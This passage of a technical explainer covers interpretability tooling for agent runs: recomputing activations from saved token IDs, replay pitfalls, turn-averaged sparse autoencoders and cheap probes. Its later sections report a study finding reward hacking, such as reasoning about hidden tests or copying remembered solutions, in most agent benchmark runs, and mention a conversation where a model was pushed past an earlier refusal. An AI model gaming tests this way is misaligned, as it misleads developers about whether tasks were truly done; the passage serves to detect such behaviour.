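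It's usually better to save the token IDs and recompute the activations when needed. At four bytes each, 100,000 IDs take 0.4 MB. One pass through the model recovers all the activations, because those at earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. By a rough calculation, this takes about 3.5 quadrillion operations, or perhaps ten seconds on one H100.

These figures apply only if the run is one growing text. Many harnesses rebuild the prompt at every step, so each step needs its own pass. If an agent takes 50 steps with a fresh 20,000-token prompt each time, the total is a million tokens and 200 GB of activations.

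### Replaying the run exactly

Recomputing activations is reliable only from saved token IDs, because re-encoding logged text can give different tokens. One changed token can alter every activation after it, so the investigator could end up explaining a state the model was never in. An extra token also shifts everything after it by one position, so notes about where a feature was active no longer match.

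Logged text can also hide a mistake. vLLM's developers point out that some tool-call parsers repair broken JSON, so the log may show a valid call when the model wrote an invalid one.

Chat templates can also make a prompt rebuilt from the finished conversation differ from the text the model had at a given step. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call if the call is the last message, then drops the block once the tool's result arrives. Hugging Face tested 19 model families for this problem and found it only in Qwen3, where a one-line change fixes it.

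A bigger difficulty is that many agents rewrite their own history. Some remove old reasoning, and long-running coding agents replace dozens of turns with a summary when the context window fills up, as the Mythos 5 harness did twice. The final transcript then no longer contains the earlier prompts, so the harness has to save the token IDs of each call as it happens. vLLM has supported this since version 0.10.2.

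The same tokens may not give the same activations, because different software rounds numbers slightly differently. This is normally harmless, but many large open models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert and grow from there. In a test on Mixtral, the resulting errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors that small could still change the outcome when two options score almost equally, so it is worth checking the replay against the logged probabilities.

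### Making a long run readable

A 1,000-token turn with 128 active features per token has 128,000 feature activations at a single layer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this by averaging the activations $x_t$ over all the tokens $T$ of a turn and training an SAE on the averages:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

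The turn then has about 128 active features, regardless of its length. Features for particular words switch on and off within a turn, so they mostly average out, while features for its topic or tone persist.

Der and colleagues trained a turn-averaged sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about an hour and a half on four H100s. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. An ordinary SAE's top features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature labelled as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to show the contrast, but they also ran larger tests.

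In one test, a language model read a list of features and picked the matching turn out of ten. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. In another test, it judged which list described a turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list 77% of the time according to the team's summary in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, and 80% according to the full paper. The judge worked from a summary of the turn's content, form, voice and function, so this test favors the broad properties that averaging preserves.

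An invented selector may be a dozen tokens in a turn of several hundred, so averaging could easily hide it. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for finding the turn where an agent changed course than for explaining one wrong token. They also need an SAE trained on averaged activations. When Der and colleagues gave averaged activations to an ordinary SAE, its normalised squared error was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the SAE trained on averages.

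Averaging also makes attribution graphs smaller. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model refused a request, later complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the graph linked the nonsense to chemical names and JSON.

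Another of their experiments is closer to an agent developer's problem. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each meant to trigger one paragraph. Each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution compared with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary features gave almost the same results. A developer who wants to know which instruction an agent is following would probably learn more by deleting each paragraph in turn and resampling.

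The smaller, turn-averaged graphs are also less accurate. When Der and colleagues changed one feature and measured the effect on another, these graphs predicted the effect less well than ordinary graphs did. All the graphs were less accurate on longer conversations.

### Using probes to choose which steps to open

Probes can narrow the search with less computation. A simple probe takes an activation the model has already computed, multiplies it by one fixed list of numbers, and adds up the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, this takes about 7,000 operations per token, compared with about 15 billion to run the model. A harness can score every token during the run and save only the scores.

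Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so some cases are milder than the term "reward hacking" suggests.

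The researchers found the internal signal by taking the average difference in activations between contrasting sets of simple, artificial code examples. The web text that activated the resulting direction most strongly included passages about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output. These passages don't resemble the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a metric and not just a coding style.

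Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning. A developer who uses both should check some of the disagreements by hand, because a step that only the probe flags could be a hidden hack or a false alarm.

The case for probes is strongest when there are too many runs to read or store. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's review of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were 2,000 tokens long, saving even one layer of activations from a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B would take about 7 petabytes.

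For a single run, a probe can give the investigator a short list of steps to check. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In a 500-step run with three faulty steps, it would flag about 13 steps, of which two or three would be real faults. The investigator can then read 13 steps instead of 500 and compute SAE features for those alone. The probe may still miss a fault, and its accuracy could drop when the prompt changes. Aghzal and colleagues derived a steering direction from a probe, and it fixed far fewer invented actions once the action list had a new format. Rechecking a probe on a few dozen labelled steps is worthwhile whenever the harness changes.
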